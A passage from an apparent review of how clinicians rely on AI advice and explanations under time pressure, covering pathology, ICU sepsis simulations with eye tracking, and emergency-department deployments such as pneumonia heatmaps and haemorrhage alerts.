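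$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

This equals the ordinary weight of advice when the final answer lies between the two estimates, but it ignores direction. In the earlier fluid example, the doctor who moved from 1,000 to 1,250 millilitres has a value of 0.25, and so would a doctor who reacted against the advice to give 2,000 and gave only 500 (500 ÷ 2,000).

Rosbach and colleagues therefore also modelled the final answer as a weighted mix of the participant's own estimate and the AI's, which takes direction into account. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the participant's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Some of this shift may be noise, because hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next. No group repeated the task without AI to show how far the answers would have moved anyway.

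The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers did not report whether the countdown narrowed that gap.

### How often advice misled the experts, and how badly

To count reversals, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), a participant who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This rate was the same with and without the countdown. In another 29 estimates, the AI led a participant to correct a mistake.

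The rate understates how persuasive a wrong output was, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. But some of the reversals would probably have happened without any advice, since a pathologist who judges a borderline sample twice may place it on different sides of the threshold.

An equal count in both conditions is also weak evidence that time pressure makes no difference. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of four percentage points to a rise of four, based on a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent. The rate could have risen by more than half without the experiment detecting it.

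Severity seemed to change more. In the reversed cases, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. An earlier report on the same data, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), adds that the weight of advice in these cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65. But each condition had only 19 cases, and the researchers did not test the difference in error. A rough calculation from their figures gives an interval for that difference from about 4 points less to 21 points more with the countdown, so the increase could be due to chance.

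How much the severity of an error matters depends on the decision. When a doctor is choosing a volume of fluid, a larger error can do more harm. When the decision is whether to insert a chest drain, the patient either gets a needless drain or does not, so only the frequency of errors matters. The pathology result therefore suggests that hurrying may be dangerous when doctors choose doses, but it gives no clear evidence that hurried yes-or-no decisions are wrong more often.

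Rosbach and colleagues also looked at cases in which the pathologist and the AI had made similar mistakes, as neurosurgeons and the AI had in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Participants generally followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own first estimate, even if both were wrong. Under the countdown, participants followed the AI more overall, but whether it agreed with them seemed to matter less.

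Rosbach and colleagues doubt that their countdown reproduced the pressure of clinical work. Pathologists usually have to finish a pile of samples by the end of the day, with no time limit on each one. Participants also didn't have the patient's history, faced no consequences for a wrong estimate, and may have taken less care than they would at work. An emergency physician's time pressure may be more like a countdown, since a patient can deteriorate within minutes, but it also comes with interruptions and fear for the patient.

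### Lay people and alien patients

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect among lay people recruited online. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, which participants could easily check against the rules.

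In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw no clock, while others saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one of 60 seconds for each alien. The 60-second countdown changed colour as it ran out, but participants did not have to answer before it ended. The table compares participants who had no AI, those who saw its recommendation immediately, and those who had to give their own answer before seeing it. Accuracy is an average score, with 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for an inferior one.

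| Display | Accuracy without clock → with clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% when participants saw the AI's recommendation first. Swaroop and colleagues counted participants as overrelying when they repeated a recommendation that was wrong or inferior. Half of these recommendations were medicines that would have worked, so a person in a hurry might reasonably accept one.

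Average accuracy hardly fell because the AI was usually right, and following it saved participants time. At 41 seconds per alien, they could treat about 29 in a 20-minute session, compared with 22 if they had to give their own answer first. A department with a full waiting room might accept slightly lower accuracy to treat more patients, although this would not help those who received the wrong treatment.

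An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the clock on and off every five minutes. When the AI was shown first, overreliance was 51% with the clock off and 56% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked with the clock on kept working quickly after it was turned off. If the pathologists did the same, their experiment would have understated the effect of time pressure, because each of them worked both with and without the countdown in the same round.

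### Where people start from

A shortage of time had the opposite effect in an experiment on spatial reasoning and estimating counts. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long participants had to form their own answer and how long they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of having longer to form their own answer depended on the task.

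These results are consistent with each other if people who are short of time stay close to their starting point. Swaroop and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which a person starts from the first piece of information and adjusts away from it, but stops adjusting early when hurried. Participants who saw the AI's answer first started from it, while those in Cao and colleagues' experiment started from their own. The pathologists had recorded their own estimates two weeks earlier, but in the second round they saw the AI's number alongside the image, so they too could have started from the AI's number.

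One result fits less well. When the alien doctors gave their own answer first, overreliance rose slightly under time pressure instead of falling. However, their timer covered both stages of the decision, so they may have rushed their own answer and had little confidence in it.

If anchoring is the right explanation, an emergency physician who opens an X-ray with the red patch already on it is at greater risk. Time pressure would increase the label's influence, whether the label was right or wrong.

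### When checking is worth the effort

People may also skip a check because they judge it not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice people make by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of checking against those of accepting the answer.

They tested the idea with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the error. The experiments produced these results:

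- Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where solving the maze alone took the most effort.
- Participants followed wrong answers more often when the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it never followed a wrong answer.
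- Participants followed fewer wrong answers when each correct exit earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In a final experiment, participants gave up more pay for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighting than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues state their account in words, but a simple version of it can be written as an inequality. Let $e$ be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, $d$ the chance that a check exposes an error, $H$ the harm avoided by catching it, $t$ the time the check takes and $c$ the cost of each second of delay. Checking is worthwhile when the expected harm avoided is greater than the cost of the time:

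$$e\,d\,H > c\,t$$

The longest check worth making therefore takes $e\,d\,H/c$ seconds. Time pressure raises $c$, so the slowest checks are the first to go.

Suppose the label "pneumothorax" is wrong for 10% of patients like the man who became short of breath after a fall. Acting on a wrong label does 100 units of harm, and each second of delay does 0.1 units. If physicians catch half of the wrong labels by studying the heatmap, the check prevents an average of 5 units of harm per patient (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). The check is worthwhile if it takes less than 50 seconds.

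| Situation | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the time | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map takes 15 seconds to interpret | 5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Map takes 60 seconds to interpret | 5 | 6 | No |
| Map takes 60 seconds, but the patient is stable and delay costs 0.02 units a second | 5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Map takes 15 seconds, but only 2% of labels are wrong | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| Map takes 15 seconds, but exposes only 5% of wrong labels | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |

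The first two maps reveal the same number of errors, but doctors don't check the one that takes longer because the patient cannot wait. It would be worth checking if the patient were stable. A hospital that tested this map with unhurried doctors could therefore conclude that it worked, then find that nobody used it in an emergency.

In the fourth row, where the AI is more accurate, doctors would check nothing, and all 20 wrong labels per 1,000 patients would get through. With the less accurate AI and the quick map, doctors would catch 50 of the 100 wrong labels and miss 50. Patients would be safer with the more accurate AI, although doctors' oversight would add nothing to their safety.

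In the last row, the map seldom reveals an error. Computational tests suggest this is common for attribution maps. A physician who ignores such a map is using the limited time reasonably.

The inequality leaves out the harm a check can do when the AI is right. If studying the quick map made the physician dismiss 5% of correct labels, and each dismissal did 100 units of harm, the dismissals would do an average of 4.5 units of harm per patient (0.9 × 0.05 × 100). That would reduce the benefit of checking to 0.5 units, less than the 1.5 units of harm from the time it takes.

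### How far the account applies to doctors

The maze results support the account, but a path that crosses a wall proves the answer wrong, and few heatmaps can do that. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that highlights in image classification give incomplete information about a model and that their results may not carry over. They also doubt whether people weigh costs and benefits the same way when much more than 50 cents is at stake.

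Physicians seldom know the numbers in the inequality. Errors may be rare, and a doctor may never learn that a label was wrong, so doctors have little chance to discover how often a heatmap exposes an error. The doctor also makes the effort to check, while the patient suffers most of the harm if the doctor doesn't. Professional duty and the fear of a lawsuit reduce this imbalance but may not remove it.

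The alien experiment also raises a difficulty for the account. If people skipped checks only because time was scarce, they should have gone back to working carefully once the time limit was gone, but Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept working fast. They may have learned a more efficient method or formed a habit. If doctors form similar habits, they will not necessarily return to careful checking when the emergency department is quiet.

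### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested acute-care physicians with wrong heatmaps under a time limit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) has the most similar participants, emergency medicine providers making decisions with AI support under time pressure, but it is about whether such a system should give recommendations.

*Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* combined a time limit with heatmaps, but its participants were trainee pathologists. They had an hour to diagnose 100 slides, or 36 seconds per slide, the same as the emergency consultants' average per task. The AI-assisted group could press the space bar to show or hide a heatmap of abnormal areas. The limit was not very strict, since another trainee working as fast as possible had finished in 52 minutes. Participants changed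 groups before the untimed test in the afternoon, so simply comparing the two sessions would mix the effect of time with the effects of practice and a change of tools.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 physicians on difficult sepsis cases with imperfect AI advice, varying the form of the advice but not the time available. Without AI, the physicians chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. This limits how well physicians can check AI advice, because those who do not know the right treatment will often miss a wrong recommendation, however long they study it.

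Without an experiment that tests heatmaps under time pressure, the poor results from unhurried specialists remain the best guide to whether heatmaps would help hurried physicians catch errors. It is also unknown how much more the label itself would influence physicians when they have less time. Emergency physicians are used to deciding quickly, so a time limit that strains a pathologist may not strain them. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI, which would protect them from wrong advice but also reduce how much they benefit from right advice.

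A direct test would randomly vary the time limit and the heatmap, include both right and wrong AI outputs, and measure whether the heatmap's effect on errors changes when time is short. It would need many participants. Jabbour and colleagues compared 457 clinicians with and without heatmaps, and their estimate of the difference had a margin of error of about five percentage points. To measure equally precisely how a time limit changes that difference, researchers would need about four times as many clinicians, or roughly 1,800, if each worked under only one condition. They would need fewer if every clinician worked both with and without the limit, but habits from the hurried cases might then carry over into the unhurried ones.

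## Simulated intensive care: where doctors look and what they prescribe

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy figures why a doctor followed a wrong AI output despite an explanation. They have to measure whether the doctor looks at the explanation (attention), recognises what it implies (understanding) and departs from the advice (override). A team at Imperial College London used eye-tracking glasses to measure attention in intensive care physicians treating simulated patients with sepsis.

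### A ward round with a mannequin

The team described the experiment in two papers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the physicians looked. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what they decided.

Each of 38 physicians saw six simulated patients. Every patient was the same kind of mannequin, with a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter acting as the bedside nurse. After assessing the patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor, which raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. A large television screen then showed the AI's doses, and the physician could change the prescription.

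The researchers had written the AI's advice themselves. It was safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. In one unsafe case, the AI recommended a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Four explanations appeared on the screen with the doses:

- a sentence on how much better the model rated its recommended doses than the alternatives
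- the change in short-term risk of death that the model predicted if the doses changed
- a chart of the five variables that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three examples in the training data that had influenced the model most

### Where the physicians looked

The glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians, and senior doctors made up a smaller share of these 19 than of the whole group. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The table gives the average number per patient, with 95% confidence intervals.

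| Area | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screen, including explanations | 704 (593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) | +37% |
| Explanations | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) | +25% |

Doctors clearly paid more attention to the screen when the advice was unsafe. They made 258 extra fixations, and fixations lasted at least 135 milliseconds on average. The extra looking therefore adds up to about 35 seconds or more, which is about as long as emergency consultants have for a whole task.

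The increase in fixations on the explanations was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra looking almost entirely to the recommendation itself and conclude that the explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians. But they also calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. A rough estimate from the published intervals puts the change between four fewer fixations and 42 more. If attention to the explanations had risen by 37%, as it did for the screen as a whole, the increase would have been about 28 fixations, well inside that range. The data therefore rule out only a very large shift of attention towards the explanations.

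The physicians looked at each explanation between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as its size alone would predict. The training examples had the highest ratio, yet the physicians rated them the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The examples contained a lot of text, which takes time to read, while a doctor may take in a simple chart at a glance.

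Rated usefulness did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the ratings. It is also a reason not to use fixation counts to measure how much an explanation helped.

The physicians looked at the AI displays often, but their blinking suggests that they concentrated less on them than on the patient, chart and monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the physicians blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the displays, compared with 12.0 while looking at the other three. Neither blinking nor fixations were strongly related to how far the physicians moved towards the AI's doses.

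### Explanations that could not expose the error

For each patient, the researchers used the same four explanations with the safe and the unsafe doses, so nothing in the explanations could distinguish one from the other. At most, they could have helped indirectly, if a physician surprised by a dose had looked for a reason, found none and rejected the dose. The experiment can therefore show whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not whether an explanation that reveals the error would help them.

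The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme. Many intensive care physicians would recognise such a dose as dangerous from the number alone and would have little reason to consult an explanation. Explanations might matter more for doses that are wrong but believable, which the experiment did not include. It also had no group that saw the advice without explanations.

### What the physicians stopped

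The researchers asked each physician whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. About 13 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but that also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. The 92% figure is a fair estimate only where a senior colleague is available and would reject the advice.

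Even 83% is much better than most of the results for wrong advice on scans. But the physicians had no time pressure. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, and the 19 physicians with gaze data took 5.4 minutes on average.

The physicians also stopped many safe recommendations. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would, at these rates, stop 83 of the unsafe ones and about 261 of the 900 safe ones. Stopping the safe ones would do little harm if the physicians' own doses were just as good, but it would remove much of the benefit of a system that prescribed better than they did.

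The physicians did not look at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this to mean that the physicians made no outward attempt to "debug" the recommendation. A more favourable explanation is that they had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could compare the AI's doses with their own from memory. An emergency physician who sees the AI's label first cannot make this comparison.

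Physicians asked for a colleague's second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. But a colleague can also make a physician's decision worse. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

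A physician could refuse a dangerous dose from the AI and still prescribe something closer to it than before. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's doses. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, but their fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice. The weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the AI's dose that a physician moved, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The unsafe vasopressor doses were often far from the physicians' own, so moving even a small fraction of the way could change a prescription a lot. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have given a senior colleague a chance to correct the dose.

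### What an explanation adds to a recommended dose

An earlier experiment by the same team included a comparison that the simulation lacked. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer. The AI advice came from the AI Clinician, a research system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. The table shows how much the doses differed from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data.

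| Display | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Doses given by other doctors | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation made no clear difference to the size of the change. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

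The experiment measured influence on doctors, not their ability to catch errors, because it did not classify the advice as right or wrong. An explanation that drew doctors towards good doses and away from bad ones could have produced about the same average as one that had no effect.

This explanation was unlikely to do that because it showed why the AI Clinician had placed the patient in a particular group, without showing why patients in that group should receive the recommended doses. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each. The display listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Several doctors commented that these variables did not seem physiologically plausible.

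### Clinicians who adopted part of the advice

Recordings of clinicians thinking aloud give some evidence of understanding, which neither gaze nor doses can provide. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to talk through their decisions about four real sepsis patients. The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the next three, they saw recommendations from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician: as text only, then with a SHAP chart of five variables, and finally with a chart ranking five alternative treatments. The researchers found four patterns of behaviour:

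- Seven clinicians never let the AI influence a decision.
- Twelve "negotiated". They might accept the vasopressor but not the fluid, change the amount, or postpone part of the treatment.
- Three either followed the advice or made their own decision, depending on how certain they were.
- Two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

The SHAP chart raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with text alone, but did not visibly change their decisions. About 42% of decisions fully matched the AI's recommendation with each display, compared with 33% when clinicians had not seen it. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The displays also always appeared in the same order, so growing familiarity with the AI may have raised the later ratings.

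In the recordings, one physician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the chart listed a change in blood urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove. The physician spent effort guessing at the connection. Another could not see why low urea would favour fluid over a vasopressor and rejected the advice.

The physician may have rejected the recommendation without verifying it. The SHAP chart, like the explanation in the Imperial prescribing experiment, showed only how the model had grouped the patient, while the physician was looking for a medical argument. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for that patient, so the rejection could have avoided an error or discarded good advice.

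Clinicians who adopt part of the advice are hard to classify as relying on it or overriding it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, a larger experiment from the same research group, measured whether such compromises improve decisions. A panel of experts rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but this difference could be due to chance. If the physicians who saw the recommendation had always followed it, they would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

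Physicians became more likely to choose the AI's exact plan when they saw it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose neighbouring plans, such as the same vasopressor dose with a different amount of fluid, and these were often better. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Advice can therefore improve a decision by prompting the doctor to reconsider, even if the doctor never finds out what was wrong with the advice. The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, which may be acceptable in septic shock but too slow for a collapsing lung.

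*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how each piece of AI information affects a doctor's reasoning, not only whether the doctor accepts the advice.

### Charts of variables and marks on images

These results come mostly from charts and text, which physicians check differently from heatmaps. A physician can check a finding overlay by looking for the abnormality under the mark. Confirming that the blood lactate value in a chart is correct, however, does not show that the recommended dose of fluid is right, because that depends on how the patient will respond.

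Eleven of the clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* mentioned wanting more information from the bedside as a check. One described using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs, which briefly returns blood to the heart and shows whether more fluid would help. Like a CT scan for a doubtful pneumothorax, these tests provide new evidence about the patient.

Doctors may therefore give a chart little attention because it has little for them to check, and they could give a heatmap more. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists opened most of the heatmaps but seldom studied the bar charts.

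Gaze is harder to interpret for heatmaps. The Imperial team's screen showed each explanation in its own area, so the eye-tracking glasses could record whether a physician was looking at the explanation or the patient's data. A heatmap lies on top of the X-ray, so when a physician looks at a red patch, eye tracking cannot show whether they are studying the colour or the lung beneath it.

### From looking to overriding

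An experiment on chest X-rays shows that where people look can be only loosely connected to whether they override the AI. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors to look for fluid around the lungs on 24 X-rays, six of which came with wrong advice from the AI. Half of the participants could open a card that described where to look and which signs to look for.

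When the advice was wrong, participants with the card moved their gaze between the AI's answer and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, about 40% more than the 6.0 times for those without it. The card group rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% in the other group, but Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better performance.

The researchers also recorded whether participants checked the evidence, such as by zooming in on the X-ray or opening the card. Each group saw wrong advice 168 times, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

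| Response to wrong advice | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a recorded check | 63 | 52 |
| Accepted after a check | 19 | 21 |
| Rejected after a check | 29 | 42 |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 57 | 53 |

Without the card, participants rejected the wrong advice in 60% of the cases they checked (29 of 48) and 48% of those they did not (57 of 120). Checking may have helped, or participants may have checked mainly when they already doubted the AI. In the other 40% of checked cases, participants looked at the right evidence and still accepted the wrong advice. Someone with only the gaze data would have counted these cases as careful checking.

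Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study of staff rosters instead of patients, adding explanations to AI advice reduced the median share of fixations on the roster from 71.2% to 63.5%. The study suggests that the explanations reduced the need to check the roster by hand. Checking less saves time if the advice is right, but it could let an error through.

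Nagendran and colleagues cite a spatial reasoning experiment in which people who spent more of their time looking at the AI's recommendation agreed with it more often. To learn what a doctor has understood, researchers have to ask, for example by having the doctor say what a coloured area means before deciding. But Nagendran and colleagues point out that talking through a decision adds mental effort and can change how people approach the task.

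## Use in working hospitals and what clinicians say about trust

Researchers have seldom studied AI explanations in working hospitals. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only four involved real or nearly real patient encounters in a clinical workflow. Participants in an experiment have agreed to look at the AI output, but doctors in a working hospital can ignore it or may receive it too late. In a hospital, nobody has planted the errors or knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

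### A pneumonia heatmap in the emergency department

In March 2020, two emergency departments in Southern California began showing physicians a heatmap beside each chest X-ray. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes the system and a survey of the physicians who used it.

A network estimated the probability of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air) at each pixel and coloured the pixel accordingly. The resulting map, a finding overlay, showed no overall score because the team wanted physicians to judge the image themselves, with the patient's condition in mind. The software took four minutes on average to produce a map.

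In earlier tests, the network had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6% at its best threshold. If it performed as well in the emergency department, it would have wrongly suggested pneumonia on more than a quarter of the X-rays that showed none. The software analysed 1,855 X-rays during the study, so physicians probably saw hundreds of misleading maps.

Over one month, research assistants working remotely contacted physicians during their shifts and collected 202 responses, each about one X-ray. In 41 of them (20%), the physician said the overlay had contributed to a decision. Physicians could name more than one kind of decision.

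| What the overlay contributed to | Responses | Share of all 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 | 5.9% |
| Diagnostic tests | 11 | 5.4% |
| Length of time in the department | 11 | 5.4% |
| Final diagnosis | 6 | 3.0% |
| Admission or discharge | 4 | 2.0% |
| Other | 9 | 4.5% |

Carlile and colleagues showed emergency physicians a map from a network that outlines disease, but never compared their diagnoses before and after they saw it. Ud Din and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the study as one of Grad-CAM heatmaps in which physicians did not change their diagnoses. For six X-rays, physicians said the map had contributed to the final diagnosis, which could mean that they changed their minds or became surer of what they already thought. The study's abstract reports an impact on clinical decisions, which accurately summarizes what physicians said, but the study did not measure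 the impact itself.

Some of the influence was probably good. Several physicians said they had ordered coronavirus tests because of the overlay, and some of those tests were positive in patients who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed. Others said it had helped them see subtle consolidation they had missed. But the survey had no question about whether the overlay had misled them. A physician who gave antibiotics because of a false patch would have said that the overlay contributed to the treatment plan, and that response would have counted as a case of the tool being useful.

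The survey was also voluntary, so enthusiasts or critics may be overrepresented. Carlile and colleagues present the results as a source of hypotheses and say they plan a randomised trial.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a decision support system built on several large language models. It has no heatmaps, but its evaluation in a busy emergency department shows how quickly doctors can stop using an AI tool that works well. *Nature Medicine* published the evaluation in 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results.

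The researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no harm to patients. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers had reported much larger savings. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they said SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes.

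Over the four weeks, clinicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities. Within a shift, each additional hour lowered the odds that a physician would open the software by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%).

These hourly reductions compound. If a physician opens the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Eight hours later, the odds are 1.5 × 0.72⁸, or about 0.11 to 1, so the physician opens it for about 10% of patients. The ends of the confidence interval give 3% and 25%.

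Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue. That is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier, or have more patients whose diagnosis is already settled. The decline over the four weeks needs another explanation, since doctors were presumably no more tired in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the suggestions seldom told them anything new. They still used the tool for some purposes, and the odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

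For heatmaps, the result matters most when doctors have to click to see them. Most of the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' experiment seldom wanted one, even though they were not working a shift at the time. If the man who became short of breath after a fall arrives in the ninth hour of his physician's shift, the physician may well not click to see the explanation. A heatmap that opens with the X-ray removes the need to click, but the physician can still ignore it, and click logs would not record that.

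The tool made so few errors that the evaluation provides little evidence about whether doctors catch them. One inappropriate output in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%.

### Alerts for bleeding on head scans

AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull has a longer record in hospitals. Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, followed 9,954 head CT scans at one centre in 2021. In the first phase, radiologists read 3,716 scans without AI. In the second, they read 6,238 scans with a commercial system that displayed a pop-up when it detected bleeding. The system came from the company Aidoc, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

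| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average time to report a scan with bleeding | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. For every 1,000 scans without bleeding, radiologists reported bleeding on about seven with AI and two without it. Savage and colleagues' two phases covered different months and different patients, so the AI may not have caused such a small change. Novak and colleagues found a much larger fall in specificity in their reader study of emergency head scans.

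The radiologists were specialists in brain or emergency imaging, and without AI they missed only about 10 of 735 scans with bleeding, so there was almost nothing for the software to improve. An emergency physician reading a scan alone at night might gain more from it.

Radiologists who use such a tool every day complain mainly about false alarms. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists at a US practice that reads scans remotely for hospitals nationwide. Their software, CINA, can display an overlay on the scan. The table shows how many radiologists agreed with selected survey statements.

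| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my reading | 33 (50.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 (18.5%) |
| Reviewing false alarms costs more time than the tool is worth | 22 (33.8%) |
| On a busy shift, the AI makes me less likely to miss a subtle bleed | 23 (35.4%) |
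| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess myself | 20 (30.8%) |
| I look less thoroughly after a negative AI result | 4 (6.2%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |

A quite accurate tool can still produce mostly false alarms if bleeding is rare. Suppose a hypothetical tool detects 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of scans without one. At a hospital where 200 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, it raises 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 31% of its alarms are false. At a second hospital, where only 50 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, it raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 68% are false. Radiologists at the second hospital would reasonably come to doubt every alarm, although the software is the same.

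Radiologists who trusted the AI only when it agreed with them would never change a reading because of it. But a radiologist who doubts a mark can still look again at the scan beneath it, as verification requires. About a third of the respondents said the tool helped them avoid missing bleeds.

Their answers about conflicting advice are also hard to reconcile with how radiologists behave in experiments. In the mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists did far worse when the AI suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The teleradiologists may be harder to mislead, since they had seen the software fail many times. But the survey cannot establish that, because Del Gaizo did not compare their answers with their radiology reports.

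In written comments, seven respondents said the AI output was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their report. An overlay that arrives after the decision cannot help anyone check it, and the four minutes the California software needed to produce a pneumonia map could be too long for a patient with a collapsing lung.

### How often explanations raise trust

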